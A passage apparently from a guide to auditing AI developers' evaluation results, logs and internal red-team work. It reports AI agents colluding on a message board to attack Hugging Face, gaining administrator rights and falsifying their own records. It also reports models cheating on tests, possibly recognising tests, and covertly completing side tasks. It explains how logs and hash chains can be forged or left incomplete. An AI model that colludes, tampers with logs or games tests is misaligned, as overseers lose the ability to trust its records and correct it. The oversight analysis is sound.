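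A developer can raise a reported score by running the same test repeatedly and reporting only the best result. If scores from separate runs are independent and normally distributed, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, reporting the best of ten overstates the model's score by about 3.1 points on average.

| Number of runs | Average overstatement from reporting the best, in points |
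|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 4.5 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few runs. The formula fits the real data reasonably well. On one harness, Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so the formula predicts a best run 2.2 points above the average. The actual best run was 26.4%, 2.5 points above the average.

When a test measures dangerous abilities, developers have the opposite incentive, to report low scores. If a model's true score is 81.5% and the threshold is 80%, the lowest of ten runs would score about 78.4% on average, and a developer that published only that run would report a model below the threshold. A developer could also get a misleadingly low score without being dishonest. A team that sees 82% may look for a fault in the setup, fix something small, and rerun the test, stopping when the score looks right.

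An auditor who knows that the developer did ten runs can ask for all ten scores and report their average. Without the number of runs, the auditor cannot correct the reported score, so a list of the runs matters more than any statistical method.

### Rerunning a sample of tests

Rerunning a test is the strongest check for a misconfigured harness, because the auditor sets up the test again, but it is a weak check for developers reporting only the best of several runs. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, two honest single runs can differ by 5.5 points by chance. Even if the auditor averaged ten runs, a single reported score would have to differ from that average by more than about 4.1 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Reporting the best of ten runs typically overstates the score by 3.1 points, so the auditor would typically miss it.

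Results on individual tasks vary far more between runs than overall scores do. In an experiment described in *AgentLens* (2026), researchers ran one coding agent five times with identical settings. Its overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but of 32 test points, it passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Most of the variation came from whether the agent finished borderline tasks, and much less from inconsistent grading. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software, a model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

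A developer's transcript that shows a pass and an auditor's rerun that shows a failure do not contradict each other, because the same system can pass a task on one run and fail it on another. The auditor should compare totals over many tasks, or run one task often enough to compare pass rates. Smaller differences take many more runs to detect. According to a power analysis summarised in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. An auditor with a limited budget does better to rerun the one or two tests closest to a threshold many times than to rerun every test once.

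### Private variants on a public leaderboard

A well-documented dispute over selective reporting concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Visitors ask a question and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that some developers tested several private variants of a model there and published the score of only one. Over three months shortly before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard, and 43 counting the leaderboard for images. Google had 10 in the same period. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

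"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports an experiment on Chatbot Arena in which two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The paper's simulations put the gain from choosing the best of many variants at about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. These estimates are inconsistent, so neither is reliable.

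LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It put the effect of selection at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said that the effect shrinks towards zero as visitors cast new votes on the released model. It pointed out that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error. It also said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve of arbitrary width, and so confused picking a truly better variant, which is an intended use of the leaderboard, with exploiting noise by picking a lucky score.

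The two sides' numbers are closer than they look. The identical copies had margins of about ±20 points, which means a standard error of about 10. By the formula above, the luckiest of 50 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. More votes reduce the error, and the same formula gives LMArena's 11 points when the standard error is about 5. However, a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points between scores, far more than voting noise of this size produces. Most of that gain would have to come from real differences between the variants, so LMArena is right that the simulation overstates how much luck contributes.

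LMArena's answer does not address the unpublished scores. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that its first reply left them out, since they would show the public how well a developer is doing at building useful models. LMArena later promised to mark a score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes, if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. This makes the published score more accurate, but the other variants' scores remain unpublished. Singh and colleagues wanted the leaderboard to publish every submitted variant's score permanently and to limit the number of private variants.

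New votes on a live leaderboard gradually correct a score that was inflated by luck. A benchmark score in a system card gets no such correction, so if a developer runs a fixed benchmark on 27 variants and publishes only the best score, any inflation from luck remains. The auditor therefore groups the job list by model version and asks for the scores of every variant that reached the final round. The auditor also checks that the list includes the released version, because sometimes the only scores belong to an earlier one.

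### Changed tests and moved thresholds

A developer can report every run correctly and still change what the score means by using a different version of the test. Reed and colleagues describe a case in OpenAI's 2025 report on its model o3. OpenAI used SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model troubleshoots laboratory procedures, but in an easier version with one correct answer per question. On that version, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires identifying every correct answer, and o1 scored 35% while o3 scored 44%. The easier version did not show this real improvement in a dangerous area.

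OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the report came out, so this was not deception. On a different test in the same report, OpenAI clearly explained how it had changed the format. Either way, the auditor compares the test as run with the test as designed and checks how each change affects the score.

Leaving out a comparison can mislead as well. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its chemical and biological scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the rest. The virology comparison favors Gemini, since the experts had taken the harder version of that test.

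To check whether a developer changed a threshold after seeing the results, an auditor needs a document written before the test. Suppose a developer's March plan sets the warning threshold at 40%, the model scores 43% in April, and the May system card gives the threshold as 50%. The developer may have a good reason for the change, such as new data on how experts perform. The auditor looks for that reason in a document that predates the April run, using the run date in the job list. Public documents will rarely be enough for this check. No benchmark in Reuel and colleagues' collection had a link to a plan registered before the test, although developers aren't required to publish one.

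### A missing answer counted as a "no"

The same checks apply when the evidence is a survey. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

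Anthropic wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." Outside readers could not check this claim. In May 2026, METR reported that it was inaccurate because Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, five of the 16 participants first chose an answer other than "unlikely", and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. Four then gave the lower answer. The fifth never answered the question directly, and Anthropic decided that this person had clearly been answering a different question. A correct summary would have been that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not say.

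METR found the error by checking the published sentence against the details of the follow-up, which Anthropic had shared privately. The error concerned only one answer out of 16, but the argument relied heavily on the word "none". METR rated the problem as significant and expected Anthropic to correct it, though it accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the risk because of other evidence.

Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk, not the other 11, so answers could move only toward lower risk. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it received only summaries of those conversations and could not check them against the originals. It would have been fairer to ask all 16 the clarified question.

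The survey also fails the requirement in paragraph .10 that information be precise enough for its purpose. The lowest answer employees could choose was a chance of less than 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Even 16 answers in this lowest category could not have shown that the chance was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

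## Testing internal logs and transcripts

Most checks on a developer's reported results rely on its logs and transcripts, so the auditor also has to test whether those records are complete and unaltered.

### Who writes the logs

| Log | What it records | What writes it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's attempts at training tasks and the reward for each | The training software | Staff keep only a sample, or the model interferes with the record |
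| Test | Transcripts, settings and scores | The harness | Staff drop runs, the harness skips events, or the model interferes with the record |
| Deployment | Requests, replies, tool calls and blocked outputs | The developer's servers, or a customer's | Deletion rules remove old entries, or customers keep their own logs |
| Monitoring | Alerts, and what staff did about them | Monitoring software and the staff on duty | The monitor misses an event, or staff close an alert too early |

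A raw log is usually better evidence than a summary because whoever writes the summary decides what matters. In the introduction to its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI dates its detection of suspicious activity to July 19, 2026. The report later describes alerts on June 27 and July 5 about agents in the same research systems. After the first alert, the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. Both alerts came before the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI disclosed them, but someone who read only the introduction would not learn that they began three weeks earlier. OpenAI's report is also almost all prose and omits the prompt its agents received, as Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, whereas an auditor with the transcripts could read that prompt.

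Raw logs can have gaps too. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) identifies one in SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding tasks. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends three in one reply, the harness rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar omission affected 19 of the 28 SWE-agent runs in one set, and all 19 records looked complete.

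The auditor asks the same questions about any set of records. Who selected them? What would be missing if the selection or the logging software had failed? Could any person or model have changed them? Is there a second record, written by a different person or system, to compare them with?

### The investigation at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research had to answer these questions quickly when they investigated the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI was running a hacking test in which its agents were supposed to work alone. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms and the data in unusual detail.

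On July 29, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI had investigated. OpenAI also set the period, June 26 to July 13, and could redact any non-public information. It let the investigators publish only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, although their private report contained more than 100.

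During their six days on site, the three investigators could not query the main model, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. They worked from datasets that OpenAI's staff extracted for them.

| Visit | Transcripts available | How OpenAI selected them | What METR could say about completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 200 more | By searching for signs of the intrusion | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
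| August 5–6 | The same set, about 285 in all | As before | It held a minority of the attack activity |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 in all | By adding every transcript of the test from July 7 to 13 that mentioned the board's address | It held a bit over 90% of the activity on the board |

The first selection was risky because searching for known signs of an intrusion finds only the agents that left those signs. The second selection used one simple rule that the investigators could understand and criticise.

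OpenAI provided the larger set only after tests showed how incomplete the first one was. On August 3, METR proposed a broader collection but offered to continue with the existing data if its report described the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue, saying that a complete collection would take much longer. METR then drew 100 messages at random from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack, and could match only three of them to authors in its transcripts. OpenAI's more detailed search found six. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 attack messages, estimated that METR had roughly 30% of the activity, and invited the investigators back to see more. METR's willingness to measure and report the gap probably helped to close it.

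### Testing completeness with 100 messages

METR repeated the test on the larger set by drawing 100 messages at random and having an AI agent search every transcript for the point where an agent wrote each one. The search found that point for 93 messages. For six others it identified a likely author but not where that agent wrote the message, mostly because the transcript ended too early or had lost some activity when the agent's computing environment restarted. It found no author for the remaining message. The rows of METR's table of these results add up to 101, but an error of one message hardly affects the conclusion.

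METR concluded that the agents in its dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. One author out of 100 was missing from the dataset, which puts the upper 95% limit on the missing share at about 4.7%, so the sample supports "over 95%" better than "well over". The transcript estimate is less precise, since 93 out of 100 is compatible with a true share of about 86% to 97%. A separate method suggested that restarts had lost 3% to 4% of the agents' activity, which is consistent with the transcript estimate.

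This test compares the transcripts with the board, so it cannot detect activity that left no trace on the board. Agents also sent messages elsewhere, although METR believes these were a small minority. The board's record may also be unreliable, because OpenAI copied it on July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. METR saw no agent succeed in deleting a message but could not rule out that one had.

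The investigators also checked the entries their filter had excluded. The full copy of the board had about 20 million entries, and they worked with the 1.2 million that began the way the agents' messages did. They and an OpenAI researcher examined the remaining 18.8 million and found no sign of deliberate messages. Any auditor who works from filtered data should also check the excluded data.

### What rested on OpenAI's word

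OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed nothing to the contrary. METR also relied on OpenAI's account of how it selected the first 285 transcripts and why it chose those dates. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the messages agents exchanged through the same server. METR found this consistent with its own understanding but did not investigate it carefully.

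With more time, an auditor could test some of these statements by watching OpenAI's staff run the search that produced the larger set, then reading a random sample of the runs the search left out. METR did one check of this kind. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that did much of the reading for the investigators, was also one of the two models in the attack and accounted for about 5% of the agents. METR did not catch it lying but was not confident that it would have noticed. METR did catch ordinary errors. One analysis agent left a lot of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators also ran 12 automated searches across the whole dataset but did not have time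 to take in much of the output from three of them.

About 7% of the transcripts METR received contained records that the agents had falsified, in what appeared to be small tests. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read different files from the ones METR received, but neither report explains the difference. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside the agreed scope. An auditor could check whether the files differ by requesting both versions of the affected runs and comparing them.

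Employees can falsify a stock list in a financial audit, but in an AI audit the system being audited may also produce false records. The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose deal with deception by the company, but a capable model may also deceive, and it may mislead an honest company as badly as it misleads the auditor. The auditor therefore needs to know whether the model could reach the software that writes the log or the place where the log is stored, and should not accept the log itself as proof that it could not.

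### A second record

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader can spot a false record. They changed one item in a copy of each of 115 records of coding runs. The AI reader that best told altered copies from originals flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Three human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. Another AI reader flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals.

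Comparing two records worked much better. Dai and colleagues kept a second log outside the harness, covering its traffic with the model, the programs it started and the files it changed. Items found only in the second log had been omitted from the harness's record, while those found only in the harness's record had been invented or altered. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, using rules fixed in advance and runs of a model they had not used before. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the method has yet to be tested on runs as long as those at OpenAI. The second log also takes up at least as much storage as the records it checks.

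None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. For their own runs, they could also compare the second log with copies of all 708 calls kept by the company that supplied the model, and the two matched exactly. When a developer tests its own model, it is also the supplier, so its copy is not independent. The auditor would then need a log kept by an outside cloud company, or one sent straight to the auditor as the test runs.

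Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves why an auditor needs a record besides the company's own log. If a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent, the auditor cannot establish from the log alone that the claim is true, because the log would be identical if the company had left out an unapproved email. The auditor can establish that the claim is false if an independent mail server recorded an email from the agent and a complete approval record has no approval for it. When the records allow neither conclusion, Zhao wants the auditor to call the claim undecidable and name the missing record.

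### Tamper-evident logs

A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect later changes. It relies on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Changing the data changes the hash, and finding other data with the same hash is practically impossible. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea of linking hashes into a chain to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. In the version *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, the computer calculates each entry's hash from the entry's content, its sequence number and the previous entry's hash.

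Here is a chain of three entries with invented hashes, much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run A started | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Run A scored 43% | 7c1e | b09d |
| 3 | Run B started | b09d | 52fa |

If somebody later changes 43% to 34%, the hash of entry 2 becomes, say, e618, which does not match the stored b09d. If the forger replaces b09d with e618, entry 3 still contains the old value. If the forger corrects entry 3 as well, its hash changes from 52fa to something else. An auditor who wrote down 52fa on the day will notice, but otherwise the chain will look intact, because anyone who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise notes that logs a company runs for itself still require trust in the company. A developer could easily fix this by sending the auditor its latest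 hash every day, since the hash reveals nothing useful about the contents.

Even then, the chain shows only that nobody has changed the entries since the auditor received the hash. If the harness wrote the false score of 34% in the first place, the chain is still unbroken. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues made a harness falsify its record as it ran, leaving out a reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in 14 others. Its hash chain passed verification all 28 times.

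The chain also cannot show that the developer logged every event. If Run C was never logged, its absence breaks no link. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a system of this kind, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. In Zhao's teaching example, a signed log with three emails passes every check, but the mail server shows four. A valid chain is evidence of integrity, but the auditor needs an independent list of runs to test completeness.

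### What EU law requires of logs

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results, only for certain biometric identification systems. *Article 19*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. An auditor who arrives a year after an event may therefore find no log of it.

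The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Article 12, which requires logging, now applies from December 2, 2027 to uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to products under Annex I. It covers only high-risk systems, so an auditor cannot rely on it for logs of a developer's tests of a general-purpose model. It also does not require a second record or a tamper-evident one.

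Technical standards may fill in some of the detail. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard that went out for comment in May, has clauses on storage, retention and log protection. It builds on ISO/IEC 24970, a draft international standard for AI system logging. By late September, according to Zhao, the international text had reached the final-draft stage and the European one was awaiting approval. For now, an auditor who wants an outside log or a daily hash has to negotiate for it before the tests begin, because nobody can create either afterwards.

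## Relying on a developer's internal safety and red-team work

An auditor with three weeks cannot retrace from the logs what a developer's red team, safety researchers and internal reviewers did over several months, so the auditor has to decide how much of their work to use. Financial auditors face a similar decision at companies with internal auditors, employees who check the company's controls and report to its managers and board.

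### How financial auditors decide

The IAASB's *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013) allows an outside auditor to use internal auditors' work only if the internal auditors are competent, the company's structure and policies support their objectivity, and they follow a systematic method with quality control. Even then, the outside auditor may choose to do all the work personally.

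The PCAOB's standard, AS 2605, gives more detailed criteria. To judge competence, auditors consider the internal auditors' experience, training and supervision, and the quality of their working papers (the notes and records behind their conclusions). To judge objectivity, they ask whether the head of internal audit reports to someone senior enough to act on the findings, has direct access to the board, and can be dismissed only with the board's involvement. They also look for rules that keep internal auditors from auditing an area where they recently worked or where a relative has an important post.

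Under AS 2605, auditors do more of the work themselves as the amounts grow, the risk of error rises and the evidence becomes more subjective. Internal auditors' work may be enough to confirm that a company has the equipment it recorded buying, but it cannot be enough by itself for a large asset whose value depends on uncertain estimates. A claim that a model is too weak or too well behaved to cause a catastrophe is much more like the second case, because an error could be very harmful and experts disagree about how to read the evidence.

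Outside auditors also test part of the internal work before they rely on it. They can re-examine items the internal auditors examined, or examine similar items the internal auditors did not, and compare the results. The IAASB requires outside auditors to reperform some of the work. The outside auditor still makes every significant judgement and has sole responsibility for the opinion.

When a company employs or hires a specialist, the PCAOB expects auditors to assess the specialist's knowledge and the company's influence over the specialist. It also expects them to test the company data the specialist used and evaluate the specialist's methods and assumptions. It distinguishes between assumptions the specialist developed and those managers supplied. If a red team concludes that an attack is impractical, an auditor would therefore ask who decided how much time, money and skill to assume the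 attacker had.

AS 2605 took effect in 1991 and is due for an update. The Institute of Internal Auditors has asked the PCAOB to prioritize the update because AS 2605 refers to professional standards that the institute has since replaced with new ones, which took effect in January 2025.

### Questions for a red team

Internal auditors are supposed to be objective about the activities they examine. A developer's safety team may have built the safeguards it tests, which makes it more like an accounts department checking its own entries. Under IAASB standards, if staff who do similar checks lack objectivity, competence or a systematic method, the auditor treats their checks as one of the company's controls and tests whether that control works. So an auditor can still learn from the reports of a red team that fails these conditions, but shouldn't substitute its results for the auditor's own tests.

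The accounting criteria translate into questions that the auditor can put to the team and then check against records.

| What the auditor judges | Questions for the team | Records to check |
|---|---|---|
| Objectivity | Whom does the team's leader report to? Who sets the leader's pay? Did any member help build the safeguard under test? | Organisation chart, bonus terms, past assignments |
| Influence | Can the team delay a release? Has it ever done so? | Dated release approvals and objections |
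| Competence | Has the team found serious flaws before outsiders did? | Old reports, compared with flaws that outsiders found later |
| Method | Who chose the targets, and when? Who checked the scores? | Test plans from before the first run |
| Assumptions | Did the team or its managers decide what an attacker could do? | Drafts of the attack scenarios |
| Reporting | What did the team find that the developer did not publish? | The internal report, side by side with the system card |

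A team that has never delayed a release may have had no reason to, or may have known that objecting was pointless. The auditor can ask for the last few serious concerns the team raised and trace each one to the decision that followed. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, the staff on duty advised after the first alert that the test did not need to stop. An auditor would want to know whether they had the authority to stop it and what consequences they would have faced for being wrong.

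Auditors test both old and new items because repeating only the old ones can miss problems, as an invented example shows. A red team tried 200 attacks on a model's safeguards, and 10 succeeded, a rate of 5%. The auditor repeats 20 of the attacks, picked at random, and one succeeds, which fits the report. The auditor then writes 20 new attacks of the same kind, and six succeed. If the new attacks had the same 5% chance of success, the chance of six or more successes would be about 1 in 3,000. The red team probably did what it reported, but the 5% understates how often a new attacker would succeed. One likely explanation is that the developer had improved the safeguards against the same 200 attacks.

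Sometimes the auditor also needs the developer's staff to do part of the audit, as when OpenAI's staff extracted the datasets for the Hugging Face investigators. Accountants call this direct assistance. The IAASB allows it if the company agrees in writing to let its staff follow the auditor's instructions and not to interfere. The staff may not make significant audit judgements or help check work they were involved in. According to IIA Netherlands' *FRC prohibits the use of internal audit staff*, Britain's regulator went further and banned direct assistance for accounting periods ending on or after June 15, 2014.

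A ban would be impractical for closed models because often only the developer's staff can access the systems. But auditors could ask for the written agreement and for engineers who did not work on the tests in question.

### Reviewing an argument, checking the work and repeating it

Companies and journalists use the term "external review" for three different products. A developer might argue that its model cannot escape from a test environment, citing a red team that spent 300 hours trying to make it escape and failed.

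| Product | What the outsider asks | What the outsider can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the argument | If the red team really failed for 300 hours, does it follow that the model cannot escape? | The team spent 30 hours, or had one success that it did not report |
| Checking the work | Do the transcripts and time records show 300 hours of the attacks described, and no success? | The team carried out a weak method exactly as described |
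| Repeating the work | Does another team using the same method also fail? | The method was weak both times |

An outsider could do any one of these properly and report agreement with the developer, so readers need to know which one the outsider did. Reviewing the argument takes the least effort and requires only a document.

A developer's internal safety and red-team work is also often the only evidence available. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and good scores on alignment benchmarks may mean only that training taught the model to do well on them. This is a fair description of broad claims such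 as "the risk is very low", but those claims rest on smaller factual ones, such as how many employees gave a certain answer or what share of coding sessions the company monitors, and an auditor can check many of these now.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has the longest public record of assessing a developer's internal safety work from the outside. Between October 2025 and May 2026, it published three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. The first two covered sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The third covered the risk from models automating research.

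| Review | What METR saw | What METR had tested itself | What METR took on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, an internal team's draft review, sample test data, answers to a checklist, one staff interview | Time horizons, measured earlier for other purposes | Estimates of how much more computing went into training, and most of the checklist answers |
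| March 2026: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, an internal team's draft review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Time horizons, cheating rates, early results from unreleased tests | Private explanations that settled some of its objections |
| May 2026: automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 | An internal review, the survey questions, some results of monitoring for faster research | Time horizons again | Summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with survey respondents |

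These were mainly reviews of arguments, with some checking of the work. METR does not report rerunning any of Anthropic's own tests.

#### October 2025

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared a draft of the risk report with METR on August 20, 2025, and METR then asked it to confirm or deny ten assumptions. One was that training had never directly penalised the model for writing down reasoning about misbehaviour. A model penalised for such reasoning may learn to stop writing it down while still misbehaving, which would make its written reasoning useless as a warning.

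Anthropic first answered that training pressure on the model's written reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. The evidence was in Anthropic's training records, so METR could not have found it alone, but Anthropic apparently would not have found it without METR's question. For an auditor, this is good evidence that Anthropic answers follow-up questions honestly, but also a reason not to accept its first answers.

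METR also tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen what the company wrote. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers on its internal chat and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's. The design was sound, but one interview can catch only errors that the employee knows about. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers. This safeguard takes little effort, and it makes a false answer riskier for the company because hundreds of people could recognise it.

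METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could have been doing simple misaligned reasoning without writing it down, which Anthropic's tests might not have revealed. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had improved the report in response.

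#### March 2026

METR was less comfortable with Anthropic's next report, which covered a more capable model, Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR rated its agreement with one of Anthropic's four main claims as "uncertain". Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR thought the model could probably recognise many of the tests as artificial, and that Anthropic had not studied how this changed the model's behaviour.

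METR's own tests added evidence that Anthropic's report could not. While measuring time horizons, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5. On a separate set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR warned that it had used different infrastructure and cheating checks for the two models, so the comparison is rough. The cheating still made it harder to accept that Anthropic's training had produced a reliably honest model.

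METR dropped some of its objections after exchanging private messages with Anthropic. It had suggested that Anthropic analyse transcripts to see whether the model reasoned openly about its decisions to cheat in one test. Anthropic replied that the model generally did, and METR dropped the issue. That written answer is evidence from inquiry only. Accepting it was reasonable because METR had rated the issue as minor, but Anthropic had the transcripts and could have sent a random sample.

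An error in one piece of a developer's internal work should also reduce trust in the rest. For example, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing a suspicious side task on a test called SHADE-Arena. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had problems nobody had caught. A financial auditor who found an error in a sample of internal work would reason the same way and then enlarge the sample.

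METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents.

Anthropic revised its report after seeing the first draft of METR's review, and METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones from the second version of the review. METR (2026) published both versions and told readers to use the first, since it covers Anthropic's report as METR originally received it. The first version is the right one for judging Anthropic's internal process, because the revised report already reflects some of METR's feedback.

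#### May 2026

In the third review, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found that Anthropic's report did not establish this. The report's argument depended mainly on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had miscounted a missing answer. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based only on the evidence in the original report.

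METR also objected to Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR replied that AI could still speed up progress enormously if it wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the research direction. Reviewing the argument as well as the work can expose gaps like this one, which checking every fact in the report would miss.

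METR based its agreement with Anthropic's conclusion on its own test results and on months of public use without credible reports that the model was automating any dangerous field of science. Evidence from public use is not available to someone deciding whether to release a model, or judging one that a company uses only internally. For those decisions, the weakness of Anthropic's evidence matters more than METR's agreement.

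### Later reviews and the companies' responses

Anthropic's second full risk report, in August 2026, led to two more reviews from METR, which had very different access for each. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. They could assess the argument but not whether the underlying work had been done as the report described.

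METR had the private report and extensive other internal data when it reviewed the section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. A disagreement about a threshold is more useful to a regulator than agreement that the risk is low, because thresholds are meant to trigger action before a risk becomes high.

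Anthropic has mostly responded by making concessions. It revised its drafts after METR's criticisms. When it gave METR employee-like access in October, Anthropic said it aimed to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It was also in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

Anthropic's control over the reviews loosened more slowly. It could have vetoed the March, May and October reviews outright, whereas in its statement of terms for November, METR mentions only Anthropic's right to redact. METR was free to say publicly that the March and May reviews were under way, which limited the effect of the veto, since people would have noticed if an announced review never appeared.

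Other reviewers have had to work from what Anthropic publishes. *Review of the CB risk determination* (2026) examined how the company judged the chemical and biological risk of its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. In a test of RNA sequence design, human participants had two to three hours, while the model was limited to two hours of tool use and a million tokens. The reviewers estimated that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, so the test may have understated what the model could do. They could make this criticism only because Anthropic had published the limits, and they could not measure the limits' effect without access to the model.

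Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, created to appoint some of the company's directors, had the authority to request an external review of the August report but had not done so. The trust, rather than the managers who wrote the report, would have been the client for that review.

### An internal audit function for AI companies

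Financial auditors can use AS 2605 only because so many companies have internal auditors. Few people have studied what internal audit would look like at an AI company. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose a team that reports directly to the board and examines the safety teams' work along with everything else. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice already have to say who is responsible for checking that they manage serious risks adequately, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

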